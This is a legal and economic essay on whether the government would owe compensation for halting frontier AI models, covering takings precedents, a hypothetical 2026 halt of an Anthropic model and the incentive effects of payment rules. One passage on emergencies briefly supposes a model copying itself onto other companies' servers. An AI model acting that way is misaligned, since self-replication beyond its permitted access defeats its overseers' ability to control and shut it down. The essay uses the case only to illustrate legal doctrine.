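Courts would judge most halt orders under the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above the station, and the city refused because the building was a protected landmark. The Supreme Court found no taking, since the owner could still run the station and earn a reasonable return. Under the test, judges consider the restriction's economic impact, its interference with "reasonable investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action. The Court has acknowledged having no set formula for combining these factors.

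The economic impact usually has to be very large. In *Penn Central* the Court cited older cases in which owners had lost 75% and 87.5% of their land's value without compensation. The 85% loss in the example falls between these, so even a halt that bankrupts a company might not count as a taking on this factor alone.

The developer must also prove that the order caused the loss. In the gold mine litigation, a lower court dismissed the claims of three companies that had not shown they could have continued operating without the order. Anthropic would have similar trouble proving that the June 2026 order caused its losses. Its revenue growth slowed in the following quarter, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this to several other causes, including stronger competition and users' dislike of some of its other models. The immediate market reaction was also small. Bitcoinist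 reported that a contract linked to Anthropic's value before its share listing fell by 3.7% after the order, though prices in such an unusual market are weak evidence.

In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, the Court based its decision on what the company could reasonably expect when it submitted its data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law promised to keep designated trade secrets confidential. If the EPA broke that promise and arbitration did not compensate the company adequately, there would be a taking. Companies that submitted data later knew the agency might use or publish it, so they could not claim a taking when it did. Before October 1972, the pesticide law neither promised secrecy nor authorised disclosure, but the Court held that a company in a heavily regulated industry of great public concern should have foreseen that the government might choose disclosure. Justice O'Connor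 disagreed about publishing this older data, because a separate law and the government's own practice had both kept it secret.

A standby statute would affect AI developers much as the 1978 law affected pesticide companies. Anyone who trained a model after Congress passed the statute would know that the government might halt that model. The Federal Circuit reasoned similarly about banking in *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994). It rejected a takings claim over a bank that regulators had closed, because anyone who runs a bank accepts that regulators may take control of it. Developers have a better argument for models they trained before such a law, though public concern about AI is already intense enough that they might have expected regulation. Their argument would be strongest if the government had approved a model, promised not to halt it and then halted it anyway.

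Anthropic's disclosures to investors would help the government argue that the company could not have assumed officials would never stop it. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's registration statement, which a company must file before selling shares to the public, contains about 94 pages of risks to the business. One of them is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also warned that its views on safety could provoke "disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

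That argument has limits. Anthropic published the statement in October 2026, so it is poor evidence of what the company expected when it trained Fable 5. Companies also list remote risks to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a person who acquires property after a restriction takes effect can still claim the restriction is a taking.

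Analysts' comments from June 2026 are similarly ambiguous. In Roytburg (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, the cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum argued that anyone betting on these companies should have seen government intervention coming. But he predicted that the dispute would end within 48 hours and another would follow six weeks later. An investor who agreed with him would have expected repeated short interruptions rather than a permanent ban.

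Musser describes the last factor, the character of the action, as often mysterious. Judges are more likely to find a taking when the action resembles a physical invasion than when it adjusts economic life for the common good. A safety rule that applies to every developer would look like ordinary regulation, while an order against one developer might suggest that officials had singled it out.

Anthropic could point to its dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to permit all lawful military uses of its models. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026 and found that the government had retaliated against it. A divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. But proof of a bad motive might be more useful for getting a halt order cancelled than for winning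 compensation. In the gold mine case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the ordinary remedy for arbitrary government action is an injunction.

### Temporary halts

In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners around Lake Tahoe could not build for 32 months while planners worked on new rules. The owners argued that they had lost all use of their land for that period, so the total-loss rule should apply. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the land would regain its value when the ban ended. It told judges to apply the three-factor test and treat the length of a ban as one consideration among others. It also suggested that a ban longer than a year might deserve special scepticism.

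AI models lose value much faster than land. If competitors will make a model obsolete in a year, an 18-day suspension uses up about 5% of its commercial life, while a 32-month suspension outlasts it. The developer could argue that the longer order is permanent in practice, even though officials call it temporary. This is a good answer to *Tahoe-Sierra* for a claim about one model, but a weaker one for a claim about the whole company, which could train a successor and start selling again.

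### Five orders compared

The strength of a claim depends heavily on what the government orders. The table covers cases where the developer has broken no law and the government has no emergency or nuisance defence.

| Order | Closest precedent | Developer's main difficulty | Strength of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-day suspension of one model | *Tahoe-Sierra* | Short, and the rest of the business continues | Very weak |
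| Indefinite training ban | *Central Eureka* | Existing models and chips still earn money | Weak at first, stronger with time |
| Sealing of the weights, with the developer keeping them | *Lucas* | The total-loss rule may cover only land | Uncertain |
| Sealing of the weights, with the government removing every copy | *Horne* | Whether weights count as goods | Fairly strong |
| Government operation of the company | *Pewee Coal* | Proving how much it is owed | Strong |

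A developer would probably get no compensation for an 18-day suspension like the one in June 2026. Anthropic kept selling its other models, and by October it had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. A customer that depended on the suspended model would have an even weaker claim, since the government took nothing directly from the customer.

An indefinite training ban would do more damage, because much of a developer's value lies in models it has not yet built. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its registration statement, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI. A ban on Anthropic alone could therefore ruin the company, while a ban on every developer would leave its competitive position roughly unchanged. The narrower ban would give it better evidence of economic loss and unfair treatment. Still, the gold mine owners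 were also barred from their main business, and they lost in court. A developer that could sell its existing models and rent out its chips would have more left than they did.

An order to seal the weights is the hardest case to predict. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a halted developer to preserve its weights, which suggests that the developer would keep them. The developer would then argue that the order had destroyed their value, and the government would rely on the distinction between land and other property. The developer would have a considerably stronger claim if officials took every copy, because the case would start to resemble the seizure of raisins in *Horne*, although that case was about physical goods and weights are information. If officials took one copy and left the developer another, the claim would depend more on who could use the secret and whether the government had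 promised to protect it.

If the government ran the company itself, the developer could rely on the coal case, in which the justices unanimously found a taking. A standby statute might weaken this claim if courts treated AI developers like banks. The amount of compensation would also be disputed. In jhallard's scenario, government pressure drives away leading researchers, then investors and customers, until the government controls a company that has fallen behind the frontier. Under Justice Reed's approach, a court would have to separate the losses the government caused from those the company would have suffered anyway.

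### Taking shares instead of issuing an order

Government could also gain control of a developer through its shares. Senator Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) cites law professor Ilya Somin's argument that this would probably be an unconstitutional taking, because the stock is private property and calling its transfer a tax makes no difference. A takings claim against the tax would be stronger than one against most halt orders, because the government would acquire the property itself.

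A government willing to pay could buy control of a company for much less than the whole company is worth. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, pointed out that the government could take 51% of them for $102 million instead of all of them for $200 million. The remaining shareholders might claim that the government had effectively taken their shares too. Porcaro thought they would have an easier case if the government shut the company down than if it ran the business much as before.

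At Anthropic the gap could be far wider. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a trust can elect a majority of the board through a special class of stock, and a company organised by the founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Neither holding carries any right to profits. Porcaro suggested that the government might seize only these controlling shares, for much less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic hoped to list. It could then stop the company's models through the board, without issuing a halt order.

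Ordinary shareholders might have little protection. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the company's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Directors appointed by the government could argue that they struck this balance by switching the models off. A court might still treat the seizure and the shutdown as one government act, especially if officials had planned both from the start.

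## When government may owe nothing

A developer that proves it has lost property may still receive no compensation. The government could argue that nobody has a right to use property dangerously, that officials were responding to an emergency, or that investors in a closely supervised business accept the risk of losing it. Judges developed these defences in cases about breweries, city fires and banks. How well they apply to an AI halt depends on what the government does and how long the halt lasts.

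### Dangerous uses of property

In 1881 Kansas banned the brewing of beer for ordinary drinking. Two brewers, Ziebold and Hagelin, had built their brewery when the trade was legal, and their lawyer told the Supreme Court that the ban cut the property's value from $60,000 to $5,000. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Court held that the state owed them nothing. It reasoned that all owners hold property on condition that they do not use it to injure the community, so a ban on a harmful use takes nothing from them. Kansas had also never promised to keep the old law the brewers relied on.

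Even a promise might not have helped. The Court cited a case in which a fertiliser company had built its works under a state charter. The local village could still ban the business when it began to make its neighbours sick. A developer whose model had passed an official safety review could lose for the same reason if the model later proved dangerous.

States needed little proof of danger in these early cases. In *Mugler* the Court presumed the law was valid and asked only whether it had a "real or substantial relation" to public health, morals or safety. In 1888 the Court upheld Pennsylvania's ban on butter substitutes. The legislature could decide whether to suppress the whole trade, including products with no harmful ingredients, according to a summary by the legal library Justia.

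The owner did not have to be at fault either. Cedar rust is a fungus that lives on red cedars, doing them little harm, but ruins apple trees. Virginia let its state entomologist order the destruction of infected cedars within two miles of an orchard. Some owners who had to cut down many ornamental trees received $100 for the cost of felling and kept the wood, but got nothing for the trees' value. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). It reasoned that the state had to sacrifice either the cedars or the orchards, and that doing nothing would also have been a choice. The justices saw no need to decide whether the cedars were a nuisance under the common law, the rules judges built up case by case.

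A model that serves most customers well but helps a few build weapons is in a similar position to the cedars. But relative value mattered in Virginia, where the cedars were worth little and the orchards supported a large industry. Dartmouth College economist Fischel (2004) found that the more commercially valuable interest commonly won such disputes. By that standard, a developer worth $400 billion would be harder to sacrifice than the cedars, though a serious threat to human life would probably outweigh any commercial value.

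*Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988) may be the closest precedent for a halt based on national security. Private investors had built a plant in South Carolina to recover plutonium from used nuclear fuel. In 1977 President Carter indefinitely postponed commercial reprocessing because the technology could help other countries make nuclear weapons. The Federal Circuit found no taking. The owners were in a weaker position than most AI developers because they had never received a licence to operate the plant.

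### When the government must prove the danger

In *Lucas*, the case about two beachfront lots, the Supreme Court tightened the rule for regulations that destroy all of the land's value. The majority observed that almost any regulation can be described as preventing harm, so a legislature's statement that a use is harmful isn't enough. To avoid paying compensation, the state must show that its existing property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. The Court gave the example of a nuclear plant whose owner has to remove it because it turns out to sit on an earthquake fault. The state would owe nothing, because running a plant there was always unlawful, even if nobody knew about the fault.

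Under this test, a judge considers how serious the danger is, how much the activity benefits society and how easily the owner or the government could avoid the harm by other means. The owner's case is also stronger if others are allowed to continue doing the same thing. Anthropic would have had good arguments in June 2026. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) reports that the company maintained the reported weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. Anthropic also had a new filter ready within weeks. A developer that had lost control of its model would have a much harder case, because the Court accepted that new knowledge can make a previously lawful use unlawful.

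The burden of proof may therefore depend on the size of the loss and the type of property. If a court extends the total-loss rule to model weights, the government must show that the law already prohibited what the model was doing. If the rule covers only land, or if the developer keeps some value, courts can still follow *Mugler*, which is more lenient to the government. The difference matters because, as a dissenting justice pointed out in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Kansas brewery was not a common-law nuisance.

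The government may owe nothing even if the danger it acted on turns out to have been imaginary. In a 1909 case, American soldiers in Cuba had destroyed a factory because they thought it contained the germs of a contagious disease, and the Supreme Court denied the owners compensation. The Federal Circuit also rejected a takings claim in *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994). In 1985 regulators made a surprise inspection of a New York bank, rumours of the inspection set off a run, and the regulators declared the bank insolvent. The bank's owner argued that the bank had been solvent and the regulators had made a mistake. The court replied that a mistake may support a due process claim but not a takings claim, and that the due process clause does not by itself require the government to pay money.

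A developer halted by mistake might therefore get the order cancelled but recover nothing for the months it lost. The developer would do better under the *Lucas* test, because a model that was never dangerous cannot have been an unlawful nuisance.

The defence may also not cover everything the government wants to do. The Kansas law in *Mugler* required officials to destroy the liquor, bottles and other equipment they found in an illegal brewery. Justice Field dissented on this point, arguing that the state could stop a harmful use but should not destroy things that had lawful uses. A developer could still make Field's argument if the government erased a model's weights when sealing them would have been enough.

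### Emergencies

In December 1941, as Japanese forces advanced on Manila, the US Army told several oil companies that it was requisitioning their terminals. Army personnel demolished the terminals on December 31, while Japanese troops were entering the city. The government later paid for the fuel and transport equipment that the Army had used or destroyed, but refused to pay for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952), the Supreme Court agreed that the government owed nothing more.

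The Court relied on an old rule that officials may destroy a few people's property to save a community from fire. It recalled that the Lord Mayor of London refused to pull down forty wooden houses during the fire of 1666 for fear of being sued, and half the city burned. An official deciding whether to halt a dangerous model might also hesitate for fear of a lawsuit, although a claim against the Treasury would not put the official's own money at risk.

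It mattered to the majority that the Army had destroyed the terminals without using them. In older cases, the government had to pay for equipment that the Army commandeered for its own use, even in an emergency. If officials halted a model and then ran it themselves, the government would probably have to pay for it. Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, would have required payment for the terminals because their destruction served the war effort as much as requisitioned food did. The majority declined to set rigid rules and said that each case depends on its facts.

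The Federal Circuit has since limited the emergency defence. During a wildfire in 2008, the US Forest Service lit fires to burn off fuel and destroyed 1,782 acres of a company's saleable timber. A lower court dismissed the company's claim, but the Federal Circuit revived it in *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013). Its test requires an actual emergency, an imminent danger and a response that was actually necessary. The government has to prove necessity because it is a defence. Shapiro (2026), a law professor who spent 24 years at the Justice Department, says later fire cases have left the rule confused.

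The main difficulty in applying the emergency defence to an AI halt is that the halt may outlast the emergency. Suppose officials stop a model because it is copying itself onto other companies' servers. The defence might well cover the first few days, when nobody has time to test a narrower measure. Three months later, engineers may have found a fix, and officials can hold a proper hearing. A halt still in force after two years has become a policy that Congress could have debated. The government would then have to argue that the model itself remains dangerous, because it could no longer claim that it had no time to consider alternatives.

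Courts faced a similar problem when governments closed businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020), Pennsylvania's highest court held that the governor had not taken property by closing businesses he considered nonessential, emphasising that the closures were temporary and protected lives. But in *Alford v. Walton County* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a Florida county had taken property when it barred owners from their own private beaches. In *Darby*, the Federal Circuit also revived the landlords' claims over the federal eviction ban, although it had not yet heard a full defence based on necessity.

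These rulings suggest that an emergency helps the government's case most when the government restricts a business, and much less when it interferes with an owner's right to possess property or exclude others. Most halt orders are restrictions, so the Pennsylvania case is the better guide. But the order in that case was only weeks old, and the judges had no reason to decide what would happen if the closures lasted for years.

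Some scholars think courts accept emergency arguments too readily. Thomas, in *Evaluating Emergency Takings* (2021), argues that the government should have to show with evidence that its action was necessary, instead of merely giving a rational explanation. *Disaster Tradeoffs* (2013) argues for abolishing the necessity defence altogether. Musser expects that officials could try to defend AI disclosure rules on both emergency and public-health grounds, but thinks only litigation will show whether courts accept those arguments.

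### Investors in closely supervised businesses

Banks have the least protection against a government takeover. In 1989 federal officials seized Saratoga Savings and Loan, a California lender, and later liquidated most of its assets. Its owner argued that a physical occupation always requires compensation. In *California Housing Securities Inc v. United States* (1992), the Federal Circuit rejected the claim because the lender had no right to keep the government out once the legal conditions for a seizure existed. The lender had accepted those conditions when it took federal deposit insurance. The judges distinguished the wartime seizure of the Pewee coal mine, where the government had suddenly gained the power to seize after the company went into business.

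Maine National Bank is an even closer parallel to a solvent AI developer, because it was healthy until the government made it insolvent. The Bank of New England's parent company bought it in 1985. Four years later Congress made banks liable for the deposit insurance fund's losses when another bank in the same group failed. When the Bank of New England failed in January 1991, the FDIC billed Maine National more than $1 billion, though the bank was worth only about $65 million. Regulators closed Maine National the day the bill arrived. The FDIC later reduced the bill to about $99 million, which was still more than the bank could pay.

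In *Branch v. United States* (1995), the Federal Circuit found no taking, even though Congress had passed the rule after the purchase. The court relied on more than a century of bank regulation, during which shareholders of failed banks had once owed creditors an extra sum up to the face value of their shares. Given that history, it reasoned, the owners could not reasonably expect that one bank's assets would always be safe from another's losses. The court also thought it fair to charge companies that benefited from belonging to the group and had some control over its other banks.

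AI developers have no comparable history. No federal agency licenses frontier models in general, no statute lets a receiver take over a developer because its model is dangerous, and developers have not received anything like deposit insurance in return for accepting such a power. They resemble the coal company more than the savings and loan. Developers could also cite *Golden Pacific*, in which the Federal Circuit distinguished bank shares from trade secrets on the ground that the owner of a trade secret has a right to exclude others, while a bank cannot exclude its regulator. Weights are probably trade secrets, so this distinction could matter a great deal.

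A standby statute would strengthen the government's case for paying nothing, because anyone who invested after it passed would have had notice of the halting power. The case would be stronger still if developers accepted the power in exchange for something valuable, such as a limit on their liability for accidents. However, a developer would also own data centres, older models and contracts from before the statute, and a court might have to separate those investments from the ones made with notice.

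*Fairholme Funds v. United States* (2022) suggests that the notice need not be long. Congress gave a new regulator broad powers over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in July 2008, and the regulator took control of both in early September with their boards' consent. By June 2012, the companies had drawn $187.5 billion from the Treasury. That August, the regulator and the Treasury changed the terms of this funding so that nearly all the companies' future profits would go to the government. In a later case, *Fisher*, shareholders suing on the companies' behalf claimed that the change gave the Treasury over $133 billion more than it would otherwise have received.

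The Federal Circuit held in *Fairholme* that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had lost the right to exclude the government from their property by 2008 at the latest, so they had no property on which to base a claim. This precedent is alarming for developers because many shareholders had presumably invested before the 2008 law existed. But the two companies began as parts of the federal government, their boards agreed to the takeover, and the Treasury had kept them in business, whereas an AI developer might have been thriving when the halt began.

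### Whether a legislature can announce its way out of paying

Notice alone does not defeat every claim. If it did, Congress could avoid compensation by passing a sweeping law and waiting for investors to put in new money. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), Anthony Palazzolo became the owner of coastal wetland after the state had restricted building on it, and Rhode Island's courts held that this barred his claim. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a change of owner does not make an unreasonable restriction reasonable and that a state could otherwise set a time limit on the constitutional right to compensation.

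Palazzolo still failed to show a total loss, since he could build on part of the land, and the Court sent the case back for analysis under the three-factor test. The justices in the majority disagreed about how much an owner's notice of an existing restriction should matter. Justice O'Connor thought judges should still consider it when deciding what the owner could reasonably expect, while Justice Scalia thought it should generally have no bearing on the question.

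The reasoning about expectations is partly circular, as Justice Kennedy admitted in a separate opinion in *Lucas*. If courts protect only what owners expect, and those expectations depend only on what courts protect, property becomes whatever the courts say it is. Kennedy thought objective rules and customs could limit the problem, but AI has few customs old enough to help.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shareholders raised the argument again after *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), in which a county sold a home to collect unpaid tax and kept the surplus. The Supreme Court held that a state cannot avoid paying compensation by passing a law that denies a traditional property right. The shareholders argued that *Tyler* undermined *Fairholme*, but the Federal Circuit disagreed in *Fisher v. United States* (2025) because *Fairholme* had relied on history, precedent and existing understandings as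 well as the 2008 statute.

Developers could use that explanation to challenge a new AI statute. The statute would have no long tradition of government seizure behind it, so a court might see it as the kind of shortcut that *Tyler* forbids. But the new law in the pesticide case did change what companies could expect. A standby statute would probably weaken claims over later models without eliminating them, and its effect would grow as regulation became routine.

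### Export controls and sanctions

The June 2026 order rested on export-control law, an area where claimants have a poor record. In *Chang v. United States* (1988), the Federal Circuit rejected claims by American engineers who lost their jobs in Libya when President Reagan imposed sanctions. In *767 Third Avenue Associates v. United States* (1995), it rejected a claim by a New York landlord whose Yugoslav government tenants had their assets frozen by the United States. People who do business with foreign governments must expect that relations may worsen, and the US government had not taken over the contracts for its own use.

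This line of cases would help the government with Anthropic's lost sales abroad. It fits American sales less well, because those customers were not dealing with a foreign country. According to Just Security, the order probably relied on a power to require licences for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The two models had not previously been subject to export controls, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind an earlier rule on AI exports because the rule would have stifled innovation. Anthropic could cite that announcement as evidence that it had no reason to expect a halt. A company that released a model after June 2026 would have a much weaker argument.

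### Drafting around an unknown minimum

When a real danger justifies a halt, the Constitution may require no compensation. In the earlier example, where investors lost $340 billion, it might require no payment if a court accepted any of the government's defences, but the award could approach the full amount if the court rejected them all and found that the order had taken the whole business. Nobody could calculate the amount owed on the day of the halt, because it would depend on evidence about the danger, the length of the order and the dates of particular investments.

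Congress would therefore achieve little by promising claimants whatever compensation the Constitution requires. A lender could not use that promise to price a loan, and a supplier that needed cash within weeks could not borrow against it. Congress can reduce some of the uncertainty by requiring officials to record their evidence and by setting an expiry date, which would at least separate the emergency from any long-term ban. But if it wants creditors to know in advance what they will receive, it has to write the amount, or a formula for it, into the statute.

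## Whether to pay investors more than the law requires

Congress could set compensation well above what a court would award. Supporters of a generous rule can argue that it would be fair, help developers raise money and discourage needless halts. The main objection, which comes from economics, is that if the public covers investors' losses, investors will put too much money into projects that government may have to stop.

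### Fairness to the people who lose

The best-known statement of the fairness argument comes from *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), a case about a shipbuilder's unpaid suppliers. The Supreme Court reasoned that the takings clause exists to stop government from making a few people bear costs that, in fairness, the whole public should share. By that reasoning, the public should arguably help pay for a halt that protects everyone from a dangerous model.

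The principle doesn't settle which costs the public ought to share, though. Shareholders who would have kept the profits from a risky model have a weaker claim than a small supplier, which could never have gained more than the amount of its bill. Investors also benefit from government decisions. The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow argued in *Transition Policy* (2003) that policy changes create windfalls as well as losses and that the same reasoning should apply to both. Leicht writes in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that AI developers need favourable rules on data, energy and building permits. If the public paid for halts but took no special share of the gains from those rules, the arrangement would be one-sided in investors' favour.

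Another law professor, Frank Michelman, proposed a more practical test in 1967, which compares two costs. Demoralization costs are the distress of uncompensated losers and their sympathisers, plus the output lost when people who fear the same treatment work or invest less. Settlement costs are the time, effort and money spent resolving claims, excluding the compensation itself. Under his test, government should pay compensation when settlement costs are lower than demoralization costs. It should drop the measure if each of these costs on its own would exceed the measure's net benefit.

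Suppose a halt's benefits exceed its losses by $50 billion, and refusing to pay investors would cost the economy $10 billion in future investment. The government should pay if settling the claims would cost $4 billion, but not if it would cost $15 billion. If the halt's net benefit were only $3 billion, the government should not order it in either case.

Nobody can measure demoralization precisely, so Michelman suggested signs to look for. A claim to compensation is stronger when the loss is large, unusual and easy to measure, and when the benefits of the government's action are doubtful. It is weaker when many others bear similar burdens, or when the losers had enough political influence to win concessions. By these standards, a single developer halted on disputed evidence has a much stronger claim than an industry that must pause together. AI companies also have a good deal of political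 influence, which *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists among the things that could end governments' ability to restrain AI.

Michelman's theory assumes that deliberately imposed losses discourage people more than accidental ones, because a majority that has targeted them once could do so again. That is plausible, but the June 2026 order offers little support for it. Four months after the uncompensated halt, Anthropic hoped to list its shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, though a longer halt might have frightened investors more.

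### How compensation can encourage dangerous projects

Suppose a project costs $100 million. It returns $130 million if it runs and nothing if the government halts it, and the chance of a halt is 30%. The expected return is 70% of $130 million, or $91 million, so investors do not fund it. Now suppose the government promises to refund the project's cost after a halt. The refund adds 30% of $100 million to the expected return, which rises to $121 million. Investors now fund the project and expect a profit of $21 million. But taxpayers expect to pay $30 million, so the country's expected loss is $9 million.

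The refund makes investors almost indifferent to the danger of a halt. Without it, they would refuse any project with more than about a 23% chance of being halted, but with it they would still expect a small profit at 90%.

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that uncertainty about government action is much like other business risks, and that markets usually handle it better than public relief does. For example, a private insurance policy that paid $100 million after a halt would cost at least $30 million, so the investors' expected return would still be no more than $91 million. They would be free of the risk but still wouldn't build. They would build if the government promised the same payment, because they wouldn't pay a premium for it. Kaplow (1989), in *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, showed in a formal model that free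 relief distorts investment even when private insurance covers only part of the loss.

Insurers might be unwilling to cover a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Kaplow answered that large companies usually have many shareholders, most of whom spread their money across other investments. That answer works for a pension fund with a small stake in Anthropic, but not for an employee whose wages and savings both depend on the company, or a small supplier with one big customer. If Congress wants to protect people from risk, these claimants need protection most.

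*The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984), which started this debate, found that paying landowners nothing is efficient, and paying them in full is not, when the government's decision to take land does not depend on how the owner uses it. When owners can influence the decision, neither rule is generally efficient. The second case fits AI better, because a developer can make a halt less likely by working on safety, but also by growing so large that officials are afraid to stop it.

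Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disagreed with them and argued that the compensation rule makes no difference to how much landowners invest. But in Miceli's model the landowners authorise how much land the government acquires, and AI investors have no such control over halts.

The harm may exceed the $9 million loss in the example, because stopping a dangerous model does not necessarily remove the danger. Barnett noted that a frontier model may need 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run, and that governments may be unable to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. If the prospect of a refund leads investors to fund such a model, the public could therefore face a lasting threat as well as the cost of the refund.

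Compensation would make it cheaper for developers to raise money. A lender who faces a 30% chance of losing everything must ask for about $143 million back on a $100 million loan to break even. If the government guarantees a full refund, the lender needs only $100 million. But taxpayers bear the difference, so compensation is a subsidy. Congress could instead subsidise useful AI directly, without paying more to the projects most likely to be halted.

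The argument about capital is stronger if investors fear halts that have little to do with danger. Kaplow pointed out that a government that seizes capital without paying discourages every kind of investment, whereas the prospect of losing dangerous assets discourages only dangerous investments. In June, Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (Deseret News, 2026). If investors came to believe that, they would charge more to fund safe models too.

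### What a large bill does to officials

A department that had to pay for every halt would presumably order fewer needless ones. Road building offers some evidence for this. A 1979 study by Cordes and Weisbrod, cited by Kaplow, found that federal highway money tended to shift towards states that had to pay less compensation.

Kaplow was still sceptical of the general argument, because officials do not collect the benefits of their decisions either. In the earlier example, a halt cost investors $340 billion. A department that had to cover that loss would receive nothing in return for preventing a disaster. Its officials might then wait too long in a real emergency, when they may have only hours to decide and no proof of how bad the danger is.

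Critics of government shareholdings in AI companies have raised a similar concern. Huddleston and DeHaven warned that a regulator might hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the value of a company the government partly owned. The newsletter scenarica argued in *The Shareholder's Brake* that if the Treasury owned 5% of a developer, the government would bear part of any loss in value caused by a safety restriction. A promise to pay investors full market value would expose the government to the whole loss and reward developers for becoming too expensive to stop. Leicht argued that OpenAI already has a lot to gain from growing so large that ending government support for AI would be costly.

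Congress could ease the pressure on officials by charging the cost to other AI companies, as the finance rule does. Officials would then have less reason to hesitate in an emergency, but also less reason to avoid a needless halt. Paying compensation from public funds would discourage justified halts to some extent as well as needless ones, unless the payment depended on whether the halt was justified.

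Kaplow considered making payment depend on the quality of the government's decision, but objected that anyone who can identify a bad policy would do better to change it. This objection is weaker for an emergency halt, because officials may learn only months later that a model was safe, and lifting the order then does not restore the lost revenue. Courts have also held that the takings clause does not make the government pay for its mistakes, so a statute that paid for unjustified halts would cover losses that the clause does not.

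If a third of the halts in the example are mistakes and officials stopped making them, the chance of a halt would fall to 20% and the project's expected return would be $104 million, enough to justify building it. Paying investors $130 million after each mistaken halt would give them the same expected return, but the country would still get back only $91 million if the payments didn't make officials more careful. The rule should therefore judge officials by what they knew or could have found out at the time, since they can't avoid mistakes that nobody could have spotted.

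Compensation might make developers more willing to obey a halt order instead of paying the AI Kill Switch Act's daily fine. It might also discourage evasion before an order arrives. Kaplow gave the example of a landowner who clears a forest so that the government has no reason to take the land for conservation. Similarly, an AI developer that expected a halt without compensation might move its model weights abroad.

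These benefits are uncertain. A developer that accepts the halt may still sue over the amount of compensation. Kaplow also warned that payments can buy off opposition to bad policies as well as good ones, and that the losers with the most political influence are the most likely to receive them.

### Comparing the payment rules

The table applies the main options to the same project, which is funded with $60 million in loans and $40 million from shareholders. In this example, a halt leaves nothing to sell. For simplicity, the only interest is what lenders charge to cover the risk of a halt.

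| Rule | Payment after a halt | Investors' expected return | Do investors build? | Public's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | $0 | $91m | No | $0 |
| Creditors get at least liquidation value | $0 | $91m | No | $0 |
| Creditors get full repayment | $60m | $109m | Yes | $18m |
| Refund of money spent | $100m | $121m | Yes | $30m |
| Full market value | $130m | $130m | Yes | $39m |

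Copying the finance rule would do little to encourage risky projects, because a liquidation in this case would have raised nothing for creditors. A promise to repay creditors in full would encourage such projects, because lenders would no longer need to charge for the risk of a halt and the developer would have a reason to borrow more. Shareholders would lose their whole $40 million in a halt, but they would still build, because a 70% chance of receiving the $70 million left after repaying the loans gives them an expected return of $49 million. A rule that wiped out shareholders could therefore encourage dangerous projects if it fully protected the developer's lenders. Congress could limit the problem by capping each creditor's payment, which would protect small suppliers without making large loans safe.

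A refund covers what investors put in but not the profit they hoped to make. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) gives refunds some legal support, suggesting that a developer's spending on a model may entitle it to just compensation if government restricts the model's release. But a refund would pay a wasteful developer more than an efficient one that had built an equally good model.

Supporters of full market value can point out that investors fund many failures for each success, so refunding only what they put into a successful company would leave them worse off overall. A government that forces an owner to sell land for a road also pays what the land is worth, not what the owner paid for it. This argument is strongest when the government takes over a company and uses it, and weaker when the government stops a model that nobody could have run safely, because the public then acquires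 nothing of value.

The cost could also be very high. *Wind of change*, from the newsletter betterthanrandom, estimated that buying half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at market value would cost more than $1 trillion. Half of Anthropic alone would cost $700 billion at the valuation it later sought. Promising to pay full market value would raise share prices further, because investors would no longer discount the shares for the risk of a halt. In the example, the project would be worth $91 million without the promise and $130 million with it.

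Senator Sanders has a different objection to paying AI investors in full. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he argued that companies built AI from the work of writers, scientists and many others without permission or payment. If he is right, part of a developer's market value arguably belongs to other people. But that would be a reason to pay those people whether or not the government halts a model.

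### Proposals for AI companies

The most detailed proposal for paying AI investors less than market value deals with failed companies. *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, published in January 2026 by the policy group New Consensus, would turn failed AI and financial institutions into public utilities. The government would pay only for tangible infrastructure and "proven intellectual property", not for goodwill or hopes of growth. Speculators would lose everything, executives would have to return some of their pay, and levies on industry would fund the scheme.

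In the earlier example of a developer worth $400 billion, this standard would cover the $60 billion of chips, buildings and other assets, plus whatever the models had proved to be worth, which might be a lot for a model with paying customers or nothing for one too dangerous to run. New Consensus wanted to keep taxpayers from paying bubble prices for companies that had already failed, and that reasoning is harder to apply to a healthy developer.

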